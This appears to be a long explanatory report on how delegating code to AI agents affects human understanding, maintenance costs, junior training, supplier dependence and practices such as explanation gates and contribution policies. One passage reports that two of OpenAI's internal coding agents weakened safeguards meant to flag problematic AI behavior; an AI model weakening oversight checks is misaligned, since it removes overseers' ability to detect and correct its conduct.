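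### Editing is easy, understanding is harder

Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, looked for where agents fail. Balepur also led the web game experiment, but this Microsoft Research study had no human participants. The researchers generated artificial programs so they could make a task harder in one respect while keeping everything else the same. They tested agents running on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

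The first tasks mostly involved editing. In one, the agent had to add an input to a function and pass it to every function later in the call chain. The researchers increased the number of functions to change from 5 to 200. In other versions, they added more irrelevant functions, longer calculations to trace or more instructions.

The agents' scores stayed nearly perfect on most of these tasks, whatever the size. Scores dropped only on tasks with 200 separate instructions, and Opus 4.7 still did well on those. Language models that had to rewrite the code without tools did worse as the tasks grew. The agents avoided this decline by writing small scripts to find and change the right lines, so editing 200 functions took little more reasoning than editing 5.

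The researchers then designed a task that was hard to solve with a script. They gave the agents two blocks of code that did the same calculations except for a few lines. To hide the similarity, they renamed values, reordered lines and split some calculations in two. One block might calculate a charge as `3 * days + base`, while the other added `days + days + days`, stored the result under a new name and added `base` on the next line. The agents had to move the shared calculations into one place and leave only the real differences in each block.

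Accuracy fell steeply as the blocks grew from 5 to 200 lines. The agents spent far more effort reading and analyzing the longer blocks, but their edits stayed small. They failed at working out which lines were equivalent.

The program still behaved correctly after the agents edited it in more than 90 percent of cases. When the agents failed, it was usually because they left too much code duplicated. Users wouldn't notice the duplication, but the next maintainer would find the same calculation in two places and might correct only one of them.

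Accuracy improved most when the researchers left the names of values unchanged. Agents therefore seem to rely partly on names to work out what code does. Relying on names is a weakness in old systems, where a value called `discount` may have held something else for years.

The programs in this study were random sums and products with no purpose, so the agents couldn't use knowledge of invoices or shops to guess what a line was for. The researchers also had no human scores for comparison, and matching up 200 disguised lines would exhaust most people. They did test their idea on agents' attempts to fix real faults in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. The number of reading and analysis steps predicted failure slightly better than the number of lines edited, but both correlations were weak (−0.20 and −0.16).

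Balepur and colleagues did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, and the success rates at OpenAI rose quickly during 2026, so this weakness may shrink as well. For now, if agents fail most often on the changes that require the most understanding, people who have stopped reading their code will have to make the changes they are least prepared to make.

### Long chains of changes

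A maintained program goes through hundreds of changes, and Patel's team tested only two in a row. Small differences could add up over a longer series. Suppose, for illustration, that each change has a 2 percent chance of altering error handling that no test covers. After 50 changes, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

Later changes could also correct such differences, but in the study they seldom did. In about 86 percent of the cases examined, the altered check or error handling remained after the second change. The researchers suspect that these differences accumulate over time, although their experiment was too short to show it.

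Patel and colleagues describe two benchmarks that test agents over longer series of changes. In SWE-CI, an agent changes a codebase repeatedly, and the share of tests that still pass late in the series is evidence of how good its early decisions were. SlopCodeBench measures how the code drifts as an agent keeps modifying its own work. Both resemble years of maintenance more closely than a single repair does.

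A falling score on such a benchmark would still need to be compared with how human developers do. Codebases also decay when people maintain them, as Naur's compiler did over ten years, and a company usually has to choose between agents and the developers it can afford. An agent may also do worse later in a series of tasks because those tasks are harder, rather than because the early code was bad.

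### Does an agent have a theory of the program?

Naur thought a program stays alive only while somebody has its theory, so it matters whether an agent can have one. By his definition, an agent has the theory if it can work on the program well, explain it and justify it, even though the agent isn't a person.

Agents can do much of this. An agent can read the billing program, explain how the late fee works, answer follow-up questions and add a second fee that fits the existing design. It loses this knowledge when the session ends, but it can rebuild it in the next one. Naur thought such knowledge could not be rebuilt from files alone, but the revived open-source projects are evidence against his view, and an agent can search an old codebase far faster than a newcomer can.

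The first doubt comes from Naur's requirement that a programmer be able to justify each part of a program. If a developer asks why customers whose numbers begin with 7 pay no late fee, an agent may reasonably but wrongly guess that these are test accounts, when the exemption dates from the company's purchase of a competitor. A new colleague might make the same guess, but the team would know that she wasn't there at the time. An agent explains code it has just read as confidently as code it wrote an hour ago, so a reader can easily mistake its guess for something it remembers.

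The third ability Naur described is seeing how a requested change resembles something the program already does. Finding equivalent code under different names is a narrow version of this, and the Microsoft agents failed at it as the code grew. Naur's second team went wrong in much the same way.

It seems that an agent can understand most of what a program does, but can know the reasons behind it only where somebody recorded them. A person who took over the files with nobody to ask would be in the same position. People who have worked on the program for years also know things that nobody wrote down.

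A team can test this on its own system. It could pick ten design decisions whose reasons a long-serving maintainer remembers, ask an agent to explain each one and count the correct answers. The team could also request a change that should reuse an existing part of the program, as in Naur's compiler case, and see whether the agent reuses that part or writes a new one.

### The work that still falls to people

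Somebody has to decide what the system should do. An agent can point out that a new late fee would affect 4,000 customers, but whether to charge them is a business decision. According to OpenAI's September report, people there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. That partly reflects how the company chooses to work, so it doesn't prove that agents can't plan.

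Such decisions require some knowledge of the code, though less than writing it did. A manager who has never heard of the exemption for customers with a 7 can't consider whether to keep it, so she will make that decision unknowingly when she approves the renumbering.

People also step in when agents get stuck. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been a single sentence correcting a misunderstanding, but the person still had to notice the misunderstanding.

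Unusual failures are harder to hand over to agents, especially if an agent caused them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A change like that can pass every test of whether the program still runs. A reviewer has to know what the safeguard was for to recognize the problem, and a second agent can check for it only if somebody has told it the safeguard's purpose.

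People also remain accountable, if only because a company can't dismiss or sue an agent. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Her approval is worth little if it is the "fly-by" kind that van Heesch and others warned about, but she doesn't need to follow every line. Passing tests may be reason enough to approve a repair she can undo within a minute, but if the pipeline is about to send bills to 50,000 customers, she needs to know which of them should not get one.

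## When does the time saved now cost more later?

Delegation saves time as soon as the assistant writes the code, but a person who later has to work on that code may know it less well. Oertel and colleagues warn that the time saved may then have to be "paid back", and that the repayment can exceed the original saving. A simple formula shows when this happens:

net gain = S − N × p × (U + M × C)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
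|---|---|---|
| S | Time saved in writing the code | 610 seconds |
| N | Number of later tasks on that code | 1 or 20 |
| p | Chance that a person has to do any one of those tasks | 1 or 0.1 |
| U | Extra time the person needs per task to understand the code | 30 seconds |
| M | Extra faults the person misses per task | 0.34 |
| C | Average cost of a missed fault, in working time | Unknown |

The values for S, U and M are averages from the fault-finding experiment. The share of faults found was 8.5 percentage points lower in chat-written code than in handwritten code, which means an average of 0.34 fewer faults found out of the four planted.

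If a developer has to return to the code once, she loses 30 of the 610 seconds saved to slower reading, which leaves 580. Dividing 580 by 0.34 gives about 1,700 seconds, so the saving is gone if a missed fault adds more than about 28 minutes of work.

If the code needs 20 later tasks and an agent can do nine out of ten of them, a person does two on average, and the threshold falls to about 13.5 minutes.

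| Later tasks a person does, on average | Cost per missed fault that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 minutes |
| 2 | 13.5 minutes |
| 5 | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | Almost nothing |

After 20 tasks, slower reading alone has used up the ten minutes.

Nobody measured how much time missed faults take to fix, and a few bad ones can account for most of the average. For example, 99 out of 100 missed faults might take five minutes each because a test soon catches them. The hundredth might charge customers a late fee that their contracts forbid, and take the company 25 hours to put right. The average would then be about 20 minutes, with three quarters of it coming from that one fault. In that case, delegation would lose time on average on code that people have to work on twice, although most developers who delegated would only see the time saved.

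This is an illustration, and the figures for real software could be very different. Maintainers seldom face four faults in one short method. With a single fault, people would miss only 0.085 more faults on average, and one later task would cancel the saving only if a missed fault added nearly two hours of work. The saving is also uncertain, because Oertel and colleagues estimate that coding by hand takes 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as coding with the chat (95 percent confidence interval), which is a saving of about 7 to 21 minutes.

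### What would move the threshold

Forgetting narrows the gap in knowledge, which makes delegation look better. If the gap halves every 45 days, as the survey by Krüger and others suggested for files edited on a single day, only a quarter remains after 90 days. A single task at that point would cancel the time saved only if missing a fault added about two hours of work. The formula also overstates the time lost on repeated tasks, because someone who has worked through the code once knows it better the next time.

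If the original developer has left, it may not matter how well she understood the code. In the recipe experiment by Borg and others, newcomers were not clearly slower with AI-assisted code than with handwritten code. Her understanding matters when she is still there to change the code or answer questions about it.

A program's size alone doesn't change the threshold. If a program ten times as large saves ten times as much writing, requires ten times as much extra reading and contains ten times as many extra hidden faults, the threshold for one later task is still 28 minutes. The threshold falls if reading time grows faster than writing time as programs get larger. For example, if the extra reading grew a hundredfold, to 50 minutes, the threshold would be about 15 minutes. A fault in a large system can also affect more customers, so the time lost to it is more likely to exceed the threshold.

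Better agents would leave fewer tasks to people. If an agent could do 49 out of 50 later tasks instead of nine out of ten, the threshold for 20 tasks would rise from 13.5 to 73 minutes. The remaining tasks would probably be the hardest ones, where mistakes waste more time. Even so, the change would favor delegation unless it made the average missed fault waste more than about five times as much time as before. A better agent may also leave the developer with less to do and so with less understanding, which would raise U and M.

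Patel and others found that agents solved slightly fewer tasks when they started from agents' code. The formula assumes that agents do later tasks equally well whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so it may leave out time that people would spend on whole tasks an agent could otherwise have done.

### Who gains the time and who loses it

A company can compare the time saved with the time lost later, but the two often fall to different people. A developer who delegates a change to an AI assistant in March gets credit for finishing early. If she moves to another team in May, a colleague spends the four hours finding the fault in November. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's features also has little reason to worry about the time lost in November.

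*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this conflict for a worker's skill. In the model, AI raises output immediately, but a worker learns only from the work she does without it. If she uses AI for half of her work, she ends up with half of her potential skill. Whoever sets the amount of AI use weighs output now against output later, and an impatient person gives later output less weight.

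The table shows the results of their formulas for a tool that helps novices and experts equally. It uses the settings from one of their charts and a medium strength for the tool (α = 1 in their notation). The discount rates of 10 percent a year for the worker and 33 percent for a manager with a three-year horizon come from *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends the model. All changes are relative to working without AI.

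| Who decides | Share of AI use | Output at first | Output in the long run | Total value, at the worker's discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | 12.5% | +11% | −2% | +1.6% |
| The manager | 26% | +19% | −7% | −0.3% |

The worker eventually produces less than she would have without AI, but she accepts this because the earlier gain is worth more to her. Under the manager's choice, the early gain does not make up for the later loss, an outcome Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. They find that the worker can also fall into it if her skill has value that the manager ignores, such as its value to her next employer.

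This model makes the strong assumption that skill loss depends only on how much a person uses AI. In the Trio experiment by Shen and Tamkin, the loss seemed to depend on how people used AI, and those who kept asking questions learned about as much as people without it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), which makes a similar assumption for a whole population, acknowledges that short experiments do not establish lasting skill losses. If the loss were smaller, the conflict between the manager and the worker would remain, but fewer tools would be harmful.

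### Will companies still train juniors?

Companies have long had a reason to train people too little. If a company teaches a junior developer to debug, a competitor can hire her away and get the benefit. The economist Gary Becker described this problem, and Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers got around it by giving juniors simple work that earned money while they learned. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. Junior developers similarly covered the cost of their training by fixing small bugs and writing routine code, work that AI agents can now do.

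In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo ask when such training is still worthwhile. They assume that a junior can't afford to buy training and can't credibly promise to pay for it later, so she works in exchange for it, and the senior prolongs the training to get more work from her. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI has two opposing effects on this exchange. AI takes over the simple work, which leaves the junior with less to offer, but it can also make a well-trained junior more productive, which makes training more valuable.

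The result depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which Garicano and Rayo define as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Suppose a fully trained developer produces $300 worth of work an hour and the novice $100. The ratio is 3, so the guarantee holds. If better agents raise these figures to $350 and $150, both people produce more, but the ratio falls to 2.3. The guarantee then no longer holds, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it altogether.

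A company also needs some skilled people for when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models how much a company will invest in them, using routine coding as one example. It assumes that AI does the work better than the employee when it works, so involving her reduces output today and benefits the company only through her future skill. In the model, if employees can't leave, the company keeps just enough skill to cover AI's failures, and it keeps less as AI becomes more reliable.

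Reliable AI also makes that skill harder to maintain, as Bainbridge warned. With the learning and forgetting rates in Singh and colleagues' example, she must take part in 60 percent of the work to keep her skill if AI fails 40 percent of the time, 86 percent if it fails 10 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. But as AI becomes more reliable, the company has less incentive to involve her.

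Competition for employees can change how much a company invests in its developers' skills. Developers may prefer jobs that build their skills, so a company that can't offer higher pay can attract them with such work. In the model by Singh and colleagues, this mainly benefits more skilled employees, because a further gain in skill is worth more to them on the job market. If employees respond only weakly to the chance to learn, the company in the model invests less in their skills than it would if they couldn't leave. Competition may therefore lead companies to keep their skilled developers in practice while still training too few beginners.

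### Learning from weaker mentors

Juniors can learn less even if companies hire as many of them as before. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) assumes that each novice works beside one expert, absorbs practical knowledge that nobody can write down, and ends up as skilled as that expert. When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The remaining novices work with weaker experts, so they learn less and later pass on less themselves.

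In an example that Ide charts, automation immediately raises output by 68 percent but slows later growth. Output then falls by 16 percent per period relative to an economy without the new automation, and after three periods it is slightly lower than in that economy. Ide's discount rate suggests that each period is ten years, so the reversal takes about three decades. The example is not a forecast, but it illustrates how a policy can look successful for most of a person's career and still leave the next generation worse off.

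Ide also shows how the result can reverse. If AI saves experts enough supervision time to take on more projects, the best of them may train more novices than before. Automating tasks that teach nothing also does no harm in his model. If a senior developer no longer has to correct a junior's formatting, she and her employer could choose to spend that time on explaining the billing system to two juniors.

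The evidence so far points more toward displacement. Ide cites one study in which companies that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other companies, with no change for senior staff. Another study he cites found a 16 percent relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other results are mixed. A Danish study, for example, found widespread chatbot use but little effect on earnings. None of these studies tracked where the displaced juniors went or how much they learned there, so they don't test Ide's explanation.

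### Knowledge that helps everyone

Some of what developers learn is also useful outside their company. A developer who traces a wrong date in the billing program may discover how a public software library handles leap years, and if she posts the answer online, thousands of other people can use it. If an agent fixes the date for her, she may never learn this, so she won't have an answer to post.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine this question for a whole society in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that good decisions need both general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of one's own situation, and that people acquire both through the same effort. AI advice about a person's own situation gives her less reason to make that effort. She decides better with the advice, but doesn't consider what others lose when she stops adding to general knowledge. In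 their model, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell because people turned to AI. Less activity does not necessarily mean less knowledge, since many of the missing questions may already have had answers. AI could also run its own experiments and publish the results, and some general knowledge survives in an extension of the model that allows this.

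In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains only identical groups of people who never overlap, and argues that adding older generations would change its main results. This matters for software because a senior developer may keep teaching long after she stops writing much code. But the objection is weaker if her juniors ask an AI assistant instead, as some already do.

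According to the MIT Stone Center, the policy conclusion includes a temporary ban on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Those would be drastic measures to adopt because of a theory whose central prediction nobody has tested. Better sharing of what people discover is a milder remedy, and in the model it always improves the outcome.

### When the supplier is the problem

A company that relies on an AI supplier can also lose its savings through a price rise, an outage or the withdrawal of a model. In June 2026, developers who used Anthropic's two most advanced models lost them overnight. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that on June 12 the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the U.S. government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a U.S. national. Anthropic couldn't check its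 users' nationality at scale, so it shut out everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains. The models returned on July 1, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*

Nineteen days is about 5 percent of a year, so if the 20 later tasks in the earlier example were spread evenly over a year, about one would fall in that period. If the company had no other agent, a person would have to do that task. People would then do about 2.9 of the 20 tasks instead of 2, and the threshold would fall from 13.5 to 8.7 minutes. If a weaker substitute could still do four out of five tasks, the threshold would fall only to 12.7 minutes.

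Here too, the average doesn't show how bad the worst case can be. Most maintenance can wait three weeks, but fixing a billing system that charges customers twice can't. If the team understands the system, it can stop the charges by hand. Otherwise, it may have to shut down billing until it finds an agent that can help.

Using a second American supplier doesn't remove the risk of government action. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26, under government pressure, OpenAI confirmed it would initially release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of vetted organizations. Nobody lost a model they were already using, but a customer looking to replace Fable 5 that week would have had one fewer option.

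Open-weight models offer more protection. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of these models once they publish them for anyone to download. That worries governments, but it benefits a company that has to maintain a system for ten years, because once the company has its own copy, the supplier can't switch it off or raise its price. The company does have to pay for machines to run the model and keep them working, and if it rents them, it still depends on their owner.

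An open-weight model can replace an agent only if it can work with the code the agent wrote. A strong agent may have built a system that a weaker one can't safely change. A company could test the substitute before an emergency by giving it last month's maintenance tasks and counting how many it completes.

Price matters even if the service never fails. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, the ten minutes saved in the example are worth about $10. If the assistant costs $2 for the task, most of that gain remains, but at $10 there is no gain left, even before anyone has to maintain the code. Competition between suppliers should keep prices down, and so should customers' ability to do the work themselves. If a team can no longer work without an assistant, its only alternative to paying a higher price is to switch suppliers.

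### Predictions for three kinds of software

Delegating code to an AI assistant should save time on software that people soon throw away, such as a script for a week's data analysis, even if nobody understands the code, because there is hardly any later work in which to lose the time saved. This prediction would be wrong if delegated scripts took as long as handwritten ones, counting all recorded hours, including repairs. It doesn't cover short-lived scripts that can do lasting damage, such as one that moves every customer's payment records to a new database.

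Ordinary business software, such as an online shop or a booking system, may last for years, but its owners can usually reverse a mistake. For such software, delegating changes to AI agents should save time overall, although the few failures that agents can't fix should take longer to repair. To test this, researchers could follow similar systems for three years and compare teams that delegate most changes with teams that write most changes themselves. If the delegating teams spent more hours in total, the predicted saving would be wrong. The worry about lost understanding would also be wrong, at least for this kind of software, if those teams repaired the difficult failures just as fast.

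Delegation without careful study should lose the most time later in safety-critical software that must last for decades, such as the control program of a railway signal. Suppose each missed fault takes an average of 100 hours to investigate and retest, and a piece of code needs two later tasks. Delegation that saves ten minutes would then break even only if it added fewer than one missed fault per 1,300 such tasks. In the fault-finding experiment, delegation added about one missed fault for every three searches. Careful testing would catch most of these faults, but it would have to catch nearly all of them for delegation to break even.

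This prediction would be wrong if, over ten years, teams that delegated without studying the code had as few serious faults, and repaired them as quickly, as teams that knew their code well. That could happen if agents found enough of the faults that people overlook. M would then be negative, and the company would gain from delegation in both writing and maintaining the code.

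## Which practices preserve understanding, and do they work?

Developers who delegate no longer learn the code as a by-product of writing it, so a team that wants to know its system has to make time for learning it. Tavantzis and colleagues collected practitioners' proposals for doing this. The main ones work in different ways and cost different things:

| Proposal | How it should help | What it costs |
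|---|---|---|
| Explain a change before accepting it | The developer has to work out how the code behaves | Time on every change |
| Write the interfaces by hand and delegate the rest | The developer keeps part of the design | Thinking before the agent starts |
| Accept only changes small enough to review | The reviewer can follow the whole change | More requests and more reviews |
| Record the reasons for decisions | Maintainers can look up what the code can't show | Writing the records and keeping them current |
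| Rotate who looks after each part | Several people learn each part | Slower work after every handover |
| Hold regular walkthroughs of the code | Colleagues learn about parts they don't work on | An hour or more for everyone present |

Tavantzis and colleagues conclude that researchers still have to evaluate how well these recommendations work. The most direct evidence concerns the first one.

### Explaining a change before accepting it

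Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, ran an experiment with 78 students and recent bootcamp graduates. They knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the web framework they had to use. They had 90 minutes to build a course sign-up app. One group coded by hand, a second could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third could use it only through an "explanation gate."

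Whenever the assistant produced a block of code, the gate required the participant to explain the code's logic and how it handled state updates (changes to the data the app tracks). A second model, GPT-4o, scored the answer from 1 to 5. The code was added only if the answer scored at least 3, which required an account of how the parts affect one another. Otherwise, the model generated guiding questions and the participant tried again. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average, and most rejected answers merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code.

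Right afterwards, the experimenter switched off all AI and put a fault into every app. Each app now showed a course as added without waiting for the database to confirm it, so the course vanished when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

| Group | Average building time | Share of the app finished | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 min | 42% | 18 of 26 |
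| AI without the gate | 48 min | 100% | 6 of 26 |
| AI with the gate | 65 min | 100% | 16 of 26 |

The repair rate was 38 percentage points higher with the gate. The groups were small, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 14 to 63 points. The gate probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

The experiment's setup also favored the gate, because the gate's standard question was about state updates and the fault was in a state update. Almost two thirds of the gate users who repaired the fault said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. In a real project, nobody knows in advance which question will help with the next fault. Gate users also spent about twice as long working through their code, and Sankaranarayanan accepts that slowing people down may have helped on its own. A fourth group that had to wait just as long without explaining anything would have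 shown whether it did.

The six people who repaired the fault after using AI freely had asked it for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. Like the developers in the Trio experiment who asked about the code they received, they chose to do this themselves, so they may simply have been better programmers.

### Expecting to need the knowledge later

A gate also warns people that someone will check what they know. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) tested such a warning on students who copied arrangements of pictures on a tablet. The students could never see the original and the copy at the same time, so they could either memorize several pictures at once or keep looking back at the original, which counted as offloading.

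In the third experiment, half of the students could choose how often to look back, while the others had to copy one picture at a time. Half of each group knew that a memory test would follow. The table shows how many of the 12 pictures in each arrangement the students later put in the right place.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose how often to look back | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Had to copy one picture at a time | 1.84 | 4.18 |

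Warning students about the test more than doubled the score of those who had to offload, bringing it close to the others' scores. But the warned students who had to offload also worked more slowly, taking 45 seconds per arrangement instead of 35. The warning made no significant difference for students who could choose. It had helped such students in the second experiment, where those who expected a test looked back less often.

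Developers usually choose how much to delegate, so the less certain result is more relevant to them. A team could still reasonably tell a reviewer that she will explain the change to her colleagues next week, and give her time to prepare. The experiments don't show that she would then understand it, because remembering where a picture goes doesn't require understanding cause and effect, and even the students who offloaded most moved every picture themselves. In the Trio experiment, a similar warning didn't prevent the loss.

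### Keeping the design and limiting the amount

An interface specifies what a piece of code takes in and what it gives back. A developer who wants a late fee might write `late_fee(invoice, contract, today)` and have the agent fill in the calculation. By listing the contract, she has decided that the fee depends on it. But the agent makes other decisions she won't know about, such as how to round. In the web game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who put the requirements into technical terms understood their games somewhat better than those who copied them, but this is only weak evidence that writing whole interfaces preserves understanding.

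Small changes are easier to follow, and one practitioner's rule is never to generate more than they can review in one sitting. But if agents write 10,000 lines a week, splitting them into 50 changes of 200 lines leaves just as much to read. The rule protects understanding only if the team also accepts less code or decides which changes it can leave unread. Even then, reading may not be enough, since the survey by Krüger and others found that following other people's changes to a file hardly improved developers' knowledge of it.

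### Recording the reasons

A written record of why code behaves as it does can help after everyone who knew the reasons has left, and an AI agent can read it too. A few lines about the purchased company's contracts would have explained the late-fee exemption in the billing program. But records go out of date, and a wrong record can mislead people more than having no record.

*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype meant to make the upkeep easier. Developers place "waypoints" on a map, each standing for something worth knowing, such as a user's need, a design decision, a test or an open question. They then link the waypoints and arrange some into a tour with commentary. A tour of the exemption might go from the purchase to the contracts, then to the rule in the code and the test that protects it.

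AI helpers compare the map with recent code changes and report descriptions that no longer match. They also suggest what to record, but they can't edit the map. By default, people write the explanations themselves, because Storey expects the writing to build understanding.

Storey's own use of the tool suggests that it can help but takes effort to maintain. In one evening of AI-assisted work, she made more than 20 changes and recorded none of them. The next day, a helper pointed out that one of her new decisions contradicted an older record that the map still listed as accepted. A colleague who relied on the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did. Storey corrected the map some days later. She found the work tedious, but says it helped her return to the project after some weeks away.

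The tool's inventor fell behind in one evening, so a busy team probably will too. About twenty years ago, an earlier version of the idea struggled to attract users because the tours were hard to maintain. Storey doesn't claim that tours reduce cognitive debt. She plans to compare tours written by people, by AI and by both, and to measure the extra effort.

### Spreading knowledge among colleagues

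Rotation gives several developers a reason to work on the same code, but each of them starts to forget it after moving on. Repeated edits slow the forgetting, so a developer should probably stay with a part long enough to change it many times. Rotating every few weeks may leave each developer with only a partial memory of every part.

A one-hour walkthrough for a team of six takes six working hours in total. Practitioners also suggest that two developers retype a complicated generated algorithm together and discuss it. Any benefit would have to come from the discussion, because developers in the Trio experiment who typed out the assistant's code learned no more than those who pasted it.

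One of the less demanding proposals is a quarterly check in which the team picks files that change often and that AI mostly wrote, and finds out whether two engineers can explain each one. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using the results to judge individuals, because people would hide what they don't know.

### Assistants that explain or quiz

An assistant can also help people understand existing code. *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 32 people changed unfamiliar programs for charts and 3D images, once with a tool built on GPT-3.5 and once with a search engine. The tool explained highlighted code and related concepts at the press of a button and answered questions, but had no feature for generating code. People completed more steps with the tool, but were not significantly faster and did not score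 significantly better on questions about the code.

Newer assistants haven't clearly changed this result. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read short Java programs with and without Google's Gemini, then answered questions without it. Scores were close to the maximum either way, which left little room to detect an improvement.

While they worked, the students also pressed a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder buzzed. They reacted 11 percent more slowly when they had Gemini, which suggests a higher mental load, although they rated the effort about the same. White and colleagues see this as the hidden effort of managing the assistant. Some of the extra effort may also have gone into understanding the code, but we can't tell because scores were nearly perfect both with and without Gemini.

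Explanations on request also don't help people who never ask for them. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), the Copilot study by Qiao and others, several students said they used the assistant to generate code, not to understand it.

Some practitioners have their agent quiz them and block a change until they can explain it. Such quizzes take little work to write. Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2 fill in 12 question templates with each student's code. They used the questions to measure understanding but didn't test whether answering them improves it.

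### Drawing the system

Another kind of tool shows developers where an agent's changes fit in a program. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that draws the program as a handful of boxes, one for each thing the software does, with arrows showing how they work together. The interface highlights the boxes the agent has just changed. In an experiment, 16 developers had an agent make three successive changes to a program that turns plain text into web pages. Eight had the drawing and a chat, and the other eight had only the chat.

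| Median result | With the drawing | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Main comprehension score, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for relationships among parts, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Points for exact places in the code, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Time for the second change | 10.3 min | 14.5 min |
| Time for the third change | 9.6 min | 11.9 min |

According to the paper's abstract, the interface can support comprehension, but the two groups' main scores barely differed. Both groups scored below 40 percent on features that their own agent had just built. People with the drawing did better on relationships, which maintainers need to understand to predict what a change will break, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants could also look at their interface during the test, so some may have read the relationships off the arrows on the screen. An AI model scored the answers, with no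 independent human rater.

The times are more encouraging. People with only the chat took 4.5 minutes longer on the later changes than on the first, while those with the drawing took roughly the same time. Chou and colleagues think the drawing helped people carry what they knew from one task to the next. It did not make them careful, since all eight admitted to accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

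Similar tools have had even less testing. *Rasoi* (2026) draws the structural changes an agent makes, and twelve people used it for a week and described their experience. *CG-Diff* (2026) arranges changes by which function calls which, and seven developers thought aloud while reviewing code with it. Studies like these can help improve a tool's design, but they are weak evidence about what its users understand.

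### Rules that require understanding

Several open-source projects now make understanding a condition for contributing. Under the *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, contributors may use any tool, but they "must read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before asking others to look at it, and they should be able to answer questions during the review. The policy recommends that they write the description of the change themselves. It also bans AI from tasks labeled "good first issue," because automating these "squanders the learning opportunity" for newcomers.

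webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, for a tool that packages code for websites, repeats much of LLVM's wording. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* expects contributors to "understand and be able to explain every change you make" and to keep changes small.

The *AI Coding Policy* of Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, says that authors "must self-review and understand all code and documentation updates." Chromium requires two committers, developers with special rights in the project, to review each change, and an author who is a committer counts as one of them. If that author submits an AI agent's work without reading it, only one person has reviewed it. In April 2026, *Committer Requirements regarding AI code* (Ravichandran, 2026) announced that committers must also "independently reason through their changes." Google and Mozilla employ many of the developers who work on Chromium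 and Firefox, so the two projects' policies also show what a company can ask of its staff.

The rules exist largely to protect reviewers. LLVM's policy asks that each contribution be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. In *AI coding policy*, a message to Chromium's developers, Byers (2025) reported that reviewing was getting harder because there were more changes and some were of lower quality. He encouraged reviewers to ask, before spending time on a change, whether its author had thoroughly reviewed it.

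A reviewer can't tell from the code whether a contributor understands it, and the contributor can have an assistant answer the reviewer's questions. LLVM's policy discourages this, but it is hard to prove. A live conversation would be harder to fake, though volunteers in different time zones can rarely arrange one for every change. The policies include no data on whether contributors understand more since the rules took effect. A project could find out by asking contributors, a few months later, what a change to their code would break.

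### A team of six and a payment system

Suppose six developers maintain a payment system, and agents write nearly all of its code. The developers can't study everything, so for each part they ask whether they could undo a mistake and whether they would notice it before it did much harm.

| Part | Could they undo a mistake? | Would they notice it soon? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging cards | Only by refunding customers | Perhaps not before complaints arrive | Two people know it well |
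| Login and permissions | Not once a stranger has seen the data | Often not | Two people know it well |
| Deleting customer data | No | Often not | Two people know it well |
| Monthly report for the accountants | Yes, by sending a new one | Not always | One person studies changes, reasons in writing |
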